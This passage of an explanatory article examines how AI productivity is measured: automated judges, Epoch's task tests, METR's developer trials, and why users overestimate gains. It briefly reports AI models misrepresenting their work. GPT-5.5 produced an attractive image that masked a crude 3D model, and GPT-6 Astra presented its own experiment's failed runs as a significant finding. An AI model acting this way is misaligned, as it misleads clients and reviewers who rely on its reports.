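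One of the failures closely fits the critics' description. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have been pleased, and might have discovered the problem when the builder asked for the model.

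Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI agent that opened both versions and judged whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted the agent to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones.

| Model | Automation rate, human judges | Automation rate, automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
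| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

A developer relying on the automated judge would have thought the success rate had risen about sixfold, when it had risen two- to threefold. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center for AI Safety says the judge erred because assessing a 3D design requires opening it in specialist software and looking at it from several sides, which AI agents do badly. Human judges can make the same mistake if they skip that work.

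In OpenAI's GDPval, AI models do tasks from a range of occupations, and experts in each field grade the results. The Center for AI Safety notes that GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for expert graders. The gap could widen with newer models, since the automated judge for freelance projects also did well until it was used on them. METR suspects that its findings about SWE-bench also apply to an automatically scored version of GDPval.

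The choice of tasks can also hide where AI is most valuable. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy, since AI's effects are very uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. Their criticism is fair when valuing an AI company, because a company can earn a lot from a few kinds of work that AI does well, even if AI does most others badly.

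Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphics, short research reports and experiment design. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, its own Google account and one attempt without help. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

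That doesn't mean the models did 65 percent of the job, since the requirements they met may have been the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in so much that readers would have struggled to find the point. GPT-6 Astra designed a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

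Newer models still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI ability, and none met the standard for employees. Epoch's judges know the work and are probably hard to fool, but this is one small organisation with demanding standards, and managers send back work by human employees too. Epoch also drops tasks once AI can do them, so its test will understate how much work AI has taken over. For example, it removed basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got them right first time, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch now partly automates this work.

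### Cheap checks and expensive ones

These results differ from the mathematical ones partly because of how much work it takes to find a mistake. Suppose an AI system proves a difficult theorem in 1 of every 100 attempts. A mathematician who had to read the attempts would soon give up. With Lean, a developer can check 1,000 attempts automatically, expect about 10 correct proofs and deliver only those, without anyone reading the other 990.

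This works only if the check is almost perfect. In the next table, the judge accepts every right answer, and the false approval rate varies.

| False approval rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 40% | 10 | 396 | 2% |

Wen and colleagues found an error rate of about 40 percent when people judged a model's answers about long passages, before training on human approval made it worse. Letting the model make more attempts doesn't help such judges, because wrong answers accumulate along with the right ones.

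For most office work the check is a person's time. Let h be the hours someone needs to do a job alone, k the hours needed to check an AI's attempt, and p the chance that the attempt is good enough. If a failed attempt is useless and the person then does the whole job, trying AI first takes an average of

k + (1 − p)h

hours. This is less than h only if p is greater than k/h. Take a ten-hour job and the 15.8 percent success rate from the Remote Labor Index. If checking takes one hour, trying AI first takes about 9.4 hours on average and is just worth the trouble. If checking takes three hours, the average is 11.4 and the person would have done better to start alone. Often a failed attempt is partly usable, which improves these figures, and the formula assumes that the check catches every failure, which makes them too favourable.

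Better models raise p, but they may also raise k. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the AI researcher Ethan Mollick wrote that the best models' remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are therefore harder to describe. They are probably also harder to find. Anyone can see a missing bar in a chart, but to catch GPT-6 Astra's mistake, a reviewer had to ask why more than a fifth of the runs had returned nothing, and then doubt a conclusion that already explained it.

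## Controlled trials with software developers

A controlled trial can show whether AI saves programmers time overall, because the time taken with AI includes writing instructions, waiting, checking and starting again.

### METR's trial of early 2025

The trial that opened Karma's article is still the best-known evidence that programmers can misjudge how AI affects their productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

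Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR decided by a simulated coin flip whether the developer could use AI on each task. This produced 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers usually recorded their screens and reported the hours they spent, including time spent on changes that the project's reviewers asked for.

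Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, although tasks had taken 19 percent longer with it. METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result and paid them more for accurate answers. On average, they expected larger cuts than the developers had, of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

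The developers were wrong mainly about AI's overall effect on their speed. They forecast task times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected the most from it, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell.

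### How METR estimated the slowdown

The coin flips happened to assign AI to slightly harder tasks, which skews a simple comparison of average times. Developers had forecast that, without AI, these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes and the others 106. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, partly because the tasks with AI were harder.

Becker and colleagues therefore used a regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with several others at once:

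log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. The variable AI equals 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and ε covers everything else that made the task quicker or slower. The forecast serves as a measure of difficulty, and the coin flip couldn't affect it because developers made it beforehand.

For tasks with the same forecast, e^β is the time with AI divided by the time without it, because logarithms turn ratios into differences. A 19 percent slowdown corresponds to a coefficient β of about 0.174, since e^0.174 ≈ 1.19. If tasks with a certain forecast typically take 100 minutes without AI, they take about 119 minutes with it.

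The reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.079, which measures how much β would vary by chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

e^(0.174 − 1.96 × 0.079) ≈ 1.02 and e^(0.174 + 1.96 × 0.079) ≈ 1.39

This gives the range from 2 to 39 percent. A second method, which allows for the chance selection of both developers and tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval. Sixteen developers are a small sample for conclusions about programmers in general, although AI slowed about three quarters of the sixteen.

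### Where the time went

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote instructions for the AI, waited for its answers and reviewed them, and they were idle a little more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent of their time, and waiting took about 4 percent.

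Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and more than half of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and solved it alone.

The size of the projects and unwritten knowledge about them also contributed to the slowdown. A developer might know that an odd-looking line has to stay because older software depends on it, which the AI has no way of finding out. AI also had less to add because the developers were already experts, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. Developers gave more positive reports about unfamiliar work. One who had never used Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when code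 changes, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

The last of the five possible causes was optimism. Developers didn't have to use AI and could have stopped if they had noticed it was slowing them down, but they carried on because they thought it was helping. If that is right, the perception gap contributed to the slowdown. The team warns that it had too few tasks to establish any single cause with confidence.

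One participant maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in about a million lines of JavaScript, and has described doing nine tasks with AI and ten without. The AI wrote tests that ignored the project's conventions, even though neighbouring folders contained plenty of examples. A Gemini model kept adding a constant that doesn't exist in the official specification. One task the maintainer expected to take 30 minutes took more than four hours. The maintainer wondered whether METR had been unlucky, but decided that some estimates had been badly wrong in both directions, with AI and without it. Getting an agent to write repetitive tests had felt like a game, and more fun than writing them by hand, but was probably no faster.

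### Objections to the result

Critics attributed the slowdown to inexperience, since only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. But METR gave the developers basic training and saw no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with the tool. The one developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of experience was about 25 percent faster with AI. A second developer, who was slower with AI, later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had more than 100 hours before the study. Including both brings the estimated effect for experienced users to roughly zero, but two people are too few to establish whether experience makes a difference.

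Another possible problem is that METR paid developers by the hour, which gave them little reason to hurry. The rate was the same with and without AI, so this would distort the comparison only if AI made it easier to dawdle. It may have, since one developer admitted to using Twitter while waiting for the AI. But employees can do that too, so some of the lost time is a real effect of using a tool that makes people wait.

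The slowdown doesn't seem to have come from developers doing more work on each task when they had AI. They did write 47 percent more code per hour of forecast time with AI, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were also slowed less than the others, though this explanation predicts they would be slowed more. Inaccurate time reports don't explain the slowdown either. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25 percent based on the length of the recordings and 24 percent based on the developers' own reports.

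Another participant said afterwards that some tasks were kept out of the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. If the developers withheld a quarter of their tasks, and all tasks were equally long, AI would have had to save 57 percent of the time on the withheld tasks to cancel a 19 percent slowdown on the rest. That would have been a large saving for the tools of early 2025, though not an impossible one.

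A better objection is that time isn't the only thing that matters. After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. A developer who finishes a little later but less tired may reasonably keep paying for the tool. An employer who bought it to save time would still be disappointed.

Becker and colleagues say they have not shown that AI slows down most programmers, or that later models would slow down the ones they studied. They think the same tools could have sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

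### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
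| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus signs have confused some readers. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) was written to correct posts saying that METR had found an 18 percent boost in productivity. The 18 percent is a cut in time, which corresponds to a speed gain of 22 percent (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22), and it applies only to the ten returning developers. Both new intervals include zero, so even without the study's other problems, the data would be compatible with no gain.

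The trial also had other problems. By late 2025 many developers used coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run programs and correct their own mistakes with little supervision. More of them now refused to do half of their work without AI, even for money. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to agree to work without AI.

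Some developers who accepted the rule were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on the slow ones, working without AI would look quicker than it was. Others let an AI agent work on one task while they did something else, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Counting all the time they waited for the agent would make working with AI look slower than it was.

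### What withheld tasks do to the estimate

Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. On 70 of them AI saves 5 percent of the time, and on the other 30 it saves 60 percent. Using AI on everything would save

70 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.60 = 21.5 hours,

which is 21.5 percent of the total. Now suppose the developers can't face doing the 30 by hand and withhold half of them. The trial then covers 85 tasks, on which AI saves 3.5 + 9 = 12.5 hours, or 14.7 percent.

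| Of the 30 tasks that gain most, number withheld | Tasks in the trial | Hours that AI saves on them | Saving the trial finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 21.5 | 21.5% |
| 15 | 85 | 12.5 | 14.7% |
| 30 | 70 | 3.5 | 5.0% |

Random assignment prevents bias only among the 85 tasks that enter the trial. The researchers can't tell from the result whether developers withheld tasks, because a trial in which nobody withheld any and AI really saved 14.7 percent would produce the same result. The same problem arises when the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

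METR believes that this happened in its second trial, so the true gain was probably larger than it measured. This inference is open to doubt because developers withheld the tasks on which they *expected* a large gain, and the first trial had shown that such expectations can be far wrong. But that trial also found that developers could tell roughly which tasks suited AI better. If they still could, the withheld tasks did suit AI better, even if developers overestimated how much it would help.

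A reanalysis of the second trial supports this. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speed-up of 6 percent overall. The speed-up was 12 percent on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference between the two groups larger, and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

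TFD then guessed at what the complete data would have shown. The calculation assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing developers gained about 25 percent, the highest estimate for any developer in the trial. That gave an overall speed-up of about 20 percent. This estimate was meant to be on the high side, but it can't account for people or tasks with gains outside the range METR observed, and the developer who avoided 20-hour jobs was describing such tasks. Still, it would take many of them to reach the threefold speed that the median respondent reported in METR's survey.

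The second trial does establish that many experienced programmers had become unwilling to give up AI, even for paid work on projects of their own choosing. The reason could be speed or comfort, and METR's data can't separate the two.

### Why earlier trials found gains

Before METR's first trial, most experiments had found a benefit from AI. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished 55.8 percent faster. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes an internal trial at Google in which 96 of the company's engineers worked on a complex task typical of a large company. Three AI features made them about 21 percent faster.

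The largest experiments took place during ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), Cui and colleagues combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with the largest gains among less experienced developers. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites another analysis by Cui and colleagues, which found that pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) increased by 12.9 to 21.8 percent at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7 percent at Accenture.

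| Trial | Work | AI tool | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Simple web server, set by researchers | GitHub Copilot | Time | 56% faster |
| Google | Complex task, set by researchers | Three in-house features | Time | 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | Coding assistant | Tasks completed | 26% more |
| METR, early 2025 | Own tasks in large, familiar projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude | Time | 19% more time |

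The developers in METR's trial benefited less from AI than those in earlier studies, even though they had stronger tools. Becker and colleagues point out that the earlier studies generally used models no more capable than GPT-4, which was already well behind the leading systems by mid-2025.

The type of work is a more likely explanation. A basic web server is a common exercise, so a model has probably seen many versions of it in training. Peng and colleagues also showed the programmers the automatic tests that their code had to pass, which made the AI's suggestions easy to check. Developers in METR's trial had to satisfy reviewers with high standards, in code with many unwritten rules. They were also experts on that code. A newcomer would have been slower without an AI assistant and had more to learn from one.

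Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, reviewed 67 sources and gave a similar explanation, that AI helps most with routine coding and new projects, and helps junior programmers more than senior ones. This is plausible, but the three conditions tend to occur together. METR's trial combined experienced developers with old, complicated projects, so it can't show how much each contributed.

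The choice of outcome also matters. Cui and colleagues counted completed tasks, and a developer can complete more of them by splitting the same job into smaller pieces. METR prevented this by fixing the list of tasks in advance. Developers in its trial wrote 47 percent more lines of code per forecast hour with AI, so if METR had measured lines of code, it might have reported a large gain even though the tasks took 19 percent longer.

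The gains at Microsoft and Accenture could still be real, because a count of completed tasks includes work that AI made worth attempting, which a fixed list leaves out. But randomised field experiments don't all agree even when they count the same thing. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) note that some experiments found no significant change in the number of accepted pull requests, while another found a significant increase.

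### Evidence on coding agents

Most of these trials tested assistants that suggest code or answer questions. Developers in METR's first trial used Cursor's agent features on about half of the tasks with AI, but those were the early 2025 versions. Programmers in late 2026 often hand an agent a whole job and review the result, or run several agents at once, so the early trials provide little evidence about these ways of working.

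Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied a large rollout of newer agents at Microsoft, where engineers began using Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. Using records for tens of thousands of engineers, they estimated that those who took up the tools merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted for all four months of the study, so it was not just due to enthusiasm in the first weeks. These engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the estimate covers only what the agents added.

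The engineers chose whether to use the agents, so this was not a controlled trial. Those who had already been submitting more code were more likely to try Copilot CLI. The researchers had to estimate what adopters would have produced without the tools, and that estimate could be wrong if a surge of work both raised output and prompted people to try an agent. Microsoft also owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. The researchers say that an accepted pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found across 718 firms that slower code review held back the extra output from agents.

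METR's newest experiment avoids the problem that spoiled its second trial, because nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes an existing AI model, or trains it further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

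The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped compared with no AI. But it makes a continuing slowdown look unlikely on this kind of task. If Opus 4.6 had slowed people down as much as the tools of early 2025 did, making the work take 1.19 times as long as without AI, people with Fable 5 would still have worked about 1.5 times as fast as without AI (1.8/1.19 ≈ 1.5). For Fable 5 to have no advantage over working without AI, Opus 4.6 would have had to make the work take 1.8 times as long. The task suits AI, though, because anyone can tell whether a change worked by timing the program, while the maintainers of an old project with a million lines of code have no such simple test of whether a change belongs there.

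## Why people overestimate how much AI helps them

The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects well and had just done the work, yet they misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Several errors of judgement could produce a gap like that, and so could a change in what people choose to work on.

### Guessing how long the work would have taken

Users can only guess at the counterfactual. Repeating the task without AI afterwards doesn't help much, because by then they know the solution.

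Regular use of AI may make people worse at guessing how long work would take without it. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) reports interviews with system administrators who had come to treat AI's pace as normal and judged themselves against it even when working by hand. One described a job that took a full day by hand and 15 to 30 minutes with AI. Someone used to that pace could easily exaggerate how long their other work would take without AI.

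But people could just as easily underestimate AI's help, so a missing comparison doesn't explain why they err in its favour. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using 24 short tasks, such as adding numbers or summarising an article. They asked 600 Americans to predict how long the tasks would take with and without AI. They then timed 1,001 people, some of whom had also made predictions, after randomly assigning each to work alone or with the model GPT-4o.

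| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided time well, but thought that working with AI would take half as long as it did. These were forecasts rather than memories of finished work. Programmers may also misjudge their unaided time, which is much harder to guess for a two-day job than for adding up seven numbers.

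In a study by Yu and colleagues, participants using AI spent 49 seconds per task writing prompts and 38 seconds reading and using the replies. On the easier version of each task, AI made them ten seconds slower. Everyone in the AI group had to send at least one prompt, so some asked a chatbot for 27 + 56 when they would normally have worked it out themselves. But when another group could choose whether to use AI, they used it on 38 percent of the easy tasks.

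Practice didn't correct the error, at least in the short run. After doing two tasks with AI, people chose it for 44.5 percent of the next ones, compared with 27.7 percent among those who had started by working alone. Those who started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues measured this straight after the first tasks, so the preference for AI could be a passing habit.

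### Less effort can feel like less time

The same team suggests a reason for the error in a related experiment, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). AI did not reduce the average time people took, but it lowered the effort they reported by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. If people judge time partly by how hard they worked, they will think AI saved time when it only made the work easier. The experiment didn't test whether people judge time this way, and reported effort was only weakly correlated with time (0.26).

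On one logic exercise, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer. GPT-4o gave long answers that were hard to follow.

Programming may also take less concentration with AI. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity, eye movements, skin response and heart rate of students at two universities as they programmed. Some signals were consistent with lower mental engagement when the students had AI, though brain activity differed only in the first task and blinking only in the second. They also cite an earlier experiment in which GitHub Copilot improved neither speed nor success, yet 79 percent of participants preferred having it.

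### Forgotten minutes and memorable successes

Checking and correcting AI output can take much of the time. In another study that Burelli and colleagues cite, programmers spent 22.4 percent of their time verifying AI suggestions. People do notice some of this work. Developers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) praised AI for repetitive code and quick prototypes, but many also said they lost time to repeated prompting and incorrect output.

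Forgetting can't explain all of METR's result either. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers took about 119 minutes with it and thought they had taken about 80. They spent about 15 of the 119 minutes (13 percent) waiting for the AI or reviewing and cleaning up its output. If they had forgotten all 15, they would have remembered 104 minutes and still known that AI had slowed them down. They may also have forgotten time spent writing instructions, but they would have had to forget another 24 minutes to think the task had taken 80.

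Striking successes may account for part of the rest. If AI saves a developer five hours by finding a bug, then wastes 25 minutes on each of twelve other tasks, the gains and losses cancel, but the developer will probably tell colleagues about the bug. *I Think You Might Be Fooling Yourself With AI* (2026), by a self-declared AI sceptic, warns that stories about AI also suffer from survivorship bias. People who abandon an AI project have less reason to write about it. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments measured what people remembered.

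### Work that is worth doing only because it is cheap

Someone can correctly estimate how much time AI saves on each task and still overestimate its benefit. Suppose a developer needs ten hours to finish a main task without AI. With AI, the task takes eight hours, and the developer spends the other two building two dashboards. Each dashboard would have taken ten hours by hand but is worth only a tenth as much as the main task. The developer has done what would have been thirty hours of work in ten, but the result is worth only 20% more than the main task alone.

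| | Hours with AI | Hours by hand | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | 8 | 10 | 1.0 |
| First dashboard | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Second dashboard | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 1.2 |

The developer has done 30 hours of work in ten hours, a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.2x gain in value. METR calls jobs like these dashboards "Cadillac tasks", because people do them only once AI has made them quick. In a note on AI and research output, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) gives examples from the organisation's own work, including a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

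The developer could also have gained more by spending the two hours on another main task. With AI, that is enough time to do a quarter of one, which would have raised the value gain to 1.25x. But there may have been no other main task to do, or the developer may have enjoyed working on the dashboards more.

Even a small amount of this work can distort a speed estimate. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI speeds up nothing else, the speedup for the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x.

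### What technical workers say they gain

In METR's May 2026 survey, 349 technical workers reported median gains of 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in value, which fits the dashboard example. The largest group was 129 academics and doctoral students, followed by 87 software engineers. METR measured value by asking how many months people would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have had to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced alone.

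METR had expected a larger difference between speed and value. Questions about months and questions about fractions of value should have given roughly the same result but didn't, which shows how hard such questions are to answer. When the wording was the same for every date, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

METR's staff gave the lowest answers, and most of the highest looked doubtful. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains in value. Judging by their published work, two of them had overstated their gains. Two others described results that seemed beyond what AI agents can do. A fifth appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

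The sample isn't representative of technical workers. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2 percent of those it emailed took part. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. About 70 percent of participants were paid an average of $200.

The respondents' belief in AI seems sincere. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR gives this figure little weight because it had to estimate the salaries, and because employers receive much of the value their workers produce.

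### Surveys inside AI companies

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI helps its own staff vary widely depending on what is measured. In a March 2026 survey, employees reported a median 4x gain in output. In the second quarter, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Yet in April the company judged AI's effect on its overall rate of progress to be "well short of" a doubling.

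Kwa argues that these figures may not conflict. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their total output depends equally on code and on everything else they do. If code output rises M times and the rest stays the same, total output rises by

U = M^0.5

so eight times as much code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much research output. The company's progress also depends on computing power, which AI tools don't directly increase. On one estimate of how much labour matters, a 2.8x gain for researchers speeds up progress by only about 1.8x.

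AI-written code may also be longer than it needs to be. Kwa uses a rough figure from METR's first trial, in which developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines with AI. If all the extra lines were padding, Anthropic's eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4-fold (8/1.83), and the research gain would fall to about 2.1x. Some of the code could also be barely useful, or exist because people enjoy making it. Kwa still thinks the true gain for researchers is probably around 2.5x, but others at METR disagree.

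The staff surveys are weak evidence. According to METR, Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of two earlier models and later relied on a Slack poll of 130. METR suspects that employees base their answers on the tasks they do now, including ones they would never have attempted without AI. It recommends asking managers or productivity specialists about value instead.

### Perceived and measured effects across studies

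*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a systematic review from Leipzig University, compared the perceived and measured effects of AI coding assistants. It examined 45 papers and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. It also classified 167 results by direction, drawn from the 27 papers that studied productivity explicitly.

| Kind of measure | Results | Positive | Neutral | Mixed | Negative |
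|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's perceptions | 90 | 71.1% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Objective measures | 77 | 54.5% | 29.9% | 1.3% | 14.3% |

Perceptions were more favourable than objective results, but more than half of the objective results were positive too. The difference was statistically significant in an exploratory test that didn't account for several results coming from the same paper. The two rows also don't cover the same people doing the same work, so the difference between them doesn't measure a perception gap.

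Part of the overestimate may come from how questionnaires are worded. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" might mean that nothing changed or that AI made things worse, and researchers can't tell which. A survey built from such questions will show few losses even if there are many. Wittig and colleagues also found that five of eight results about the tools themselves, mostly comments on their accuracy, were negative. Developers often report a benefit from a tool they know is unreliable.

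In another review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), the highest estimates of how much AI helps come from users and vendors, and the lowest come from independent measurements. The extremes are about 70 percentage points apart, but they come from different tasks and measures, so most of the gap could have causes other than self-deception.

### Better scores and worse self-assessment

Exam questions allow a cleaner comparison because each has a right answer. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Afterwards, participants estimated how many they had got right and how many they would have got right without AI. The actual score without AI came from an earlier study of 3,543 people who did the same problems alone.

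| Problems right, out of 20 | With AI | Without AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' estimate | 16.50 | 11.61 | 4.89 |
| Measured score | 12.98 | 9.45 | 3.53 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 2.16 | 1.36 |

Participants overestimated their scores by 3.5 problems, but they overestimated how much AI had helped by only 1.4 problems, or about 7 percentage points. Apparently, they would have overestimated their scores by most of that amount without AI. AI did help them, and the gap between its perceived and actual benefit was much smaller than METR's.

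Participants were poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. On a scale of 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. People with more technical knowledge of AI were slightly less accurate in judging their own scores. Most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, and often they copied the problem into ChatGPT and accepted its answer.

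The team then ran a second experiment with 452 people, some with AI and some without, and offered a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the AI group again scored higher and again overestimated its scores. Since the bonus rewarded accuracy, carelessness is unlikely to explain the overestimates.

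The problem persisted with a newer model. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten similar problems with GPT-5 or a smaller OpenAI model. They overestimated their scores whether they saw only the model's answer, a summary of its reasoning or the full reasoning. Overestimation was linked to how pleasant they found the system rather than how much they trusted it. But the researchers had deliberately chosen the problems so that the models would get only half of them right, which made following the AI riskier than usual.

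### Why users may be right after all

A trial with a fixed list of tasks can't count work that people would never have attempted without AI. Some of that work is worth little, like the dashboards, but a biologist who can finally write a program to analyse years of neglected data may gain more than a speed test would show. Surveys can pick up such gains and are cheap, and METR considers them a useful complement to trials despite their faults.

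There is also very little evidence for the large perception gap among programmers. METR's own trial of 16 developers in early 2025 is the only study it knows of that compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. Apart from that trial, the most relevant surveys mostly date from 2025 or later and the most relevant experiments from 2024 or earlier, so better tools could explain some of the difference between their results.

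People can also underestimate AI's help or their own performance. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that programmers in the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues finished 56 percent faster but estimated their gain at only about 35 percent. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test and on average did better than they expected, both in the groups with AI and in the one without.

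One of the two programming trials measured a 19 percent slowdown and the other a 56 percent speed-up, a gap of 75 percentage points. The programmers estimated speed-ups of 20 and 35 percent, only 15 points apart. Two trials can't establish a pattern, but people may report a moderate gain almost regardless of the actual effect. If so, a manager who hears "about 25 percent" learns little about the true figure, which could be higher or lower.

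### How to measure a real gain

An employer can avoid most of these errors with a simple experiment. A construction firm whose staff write bids for contracts, for example, should first define the output it wants, such as a bid that a senior colleague would send to the client. Page count would be a bad measure because AI can produce pages almost without limit. If staff start writing extra bids for contracts they are unlikely to win, the firm should value those separately.

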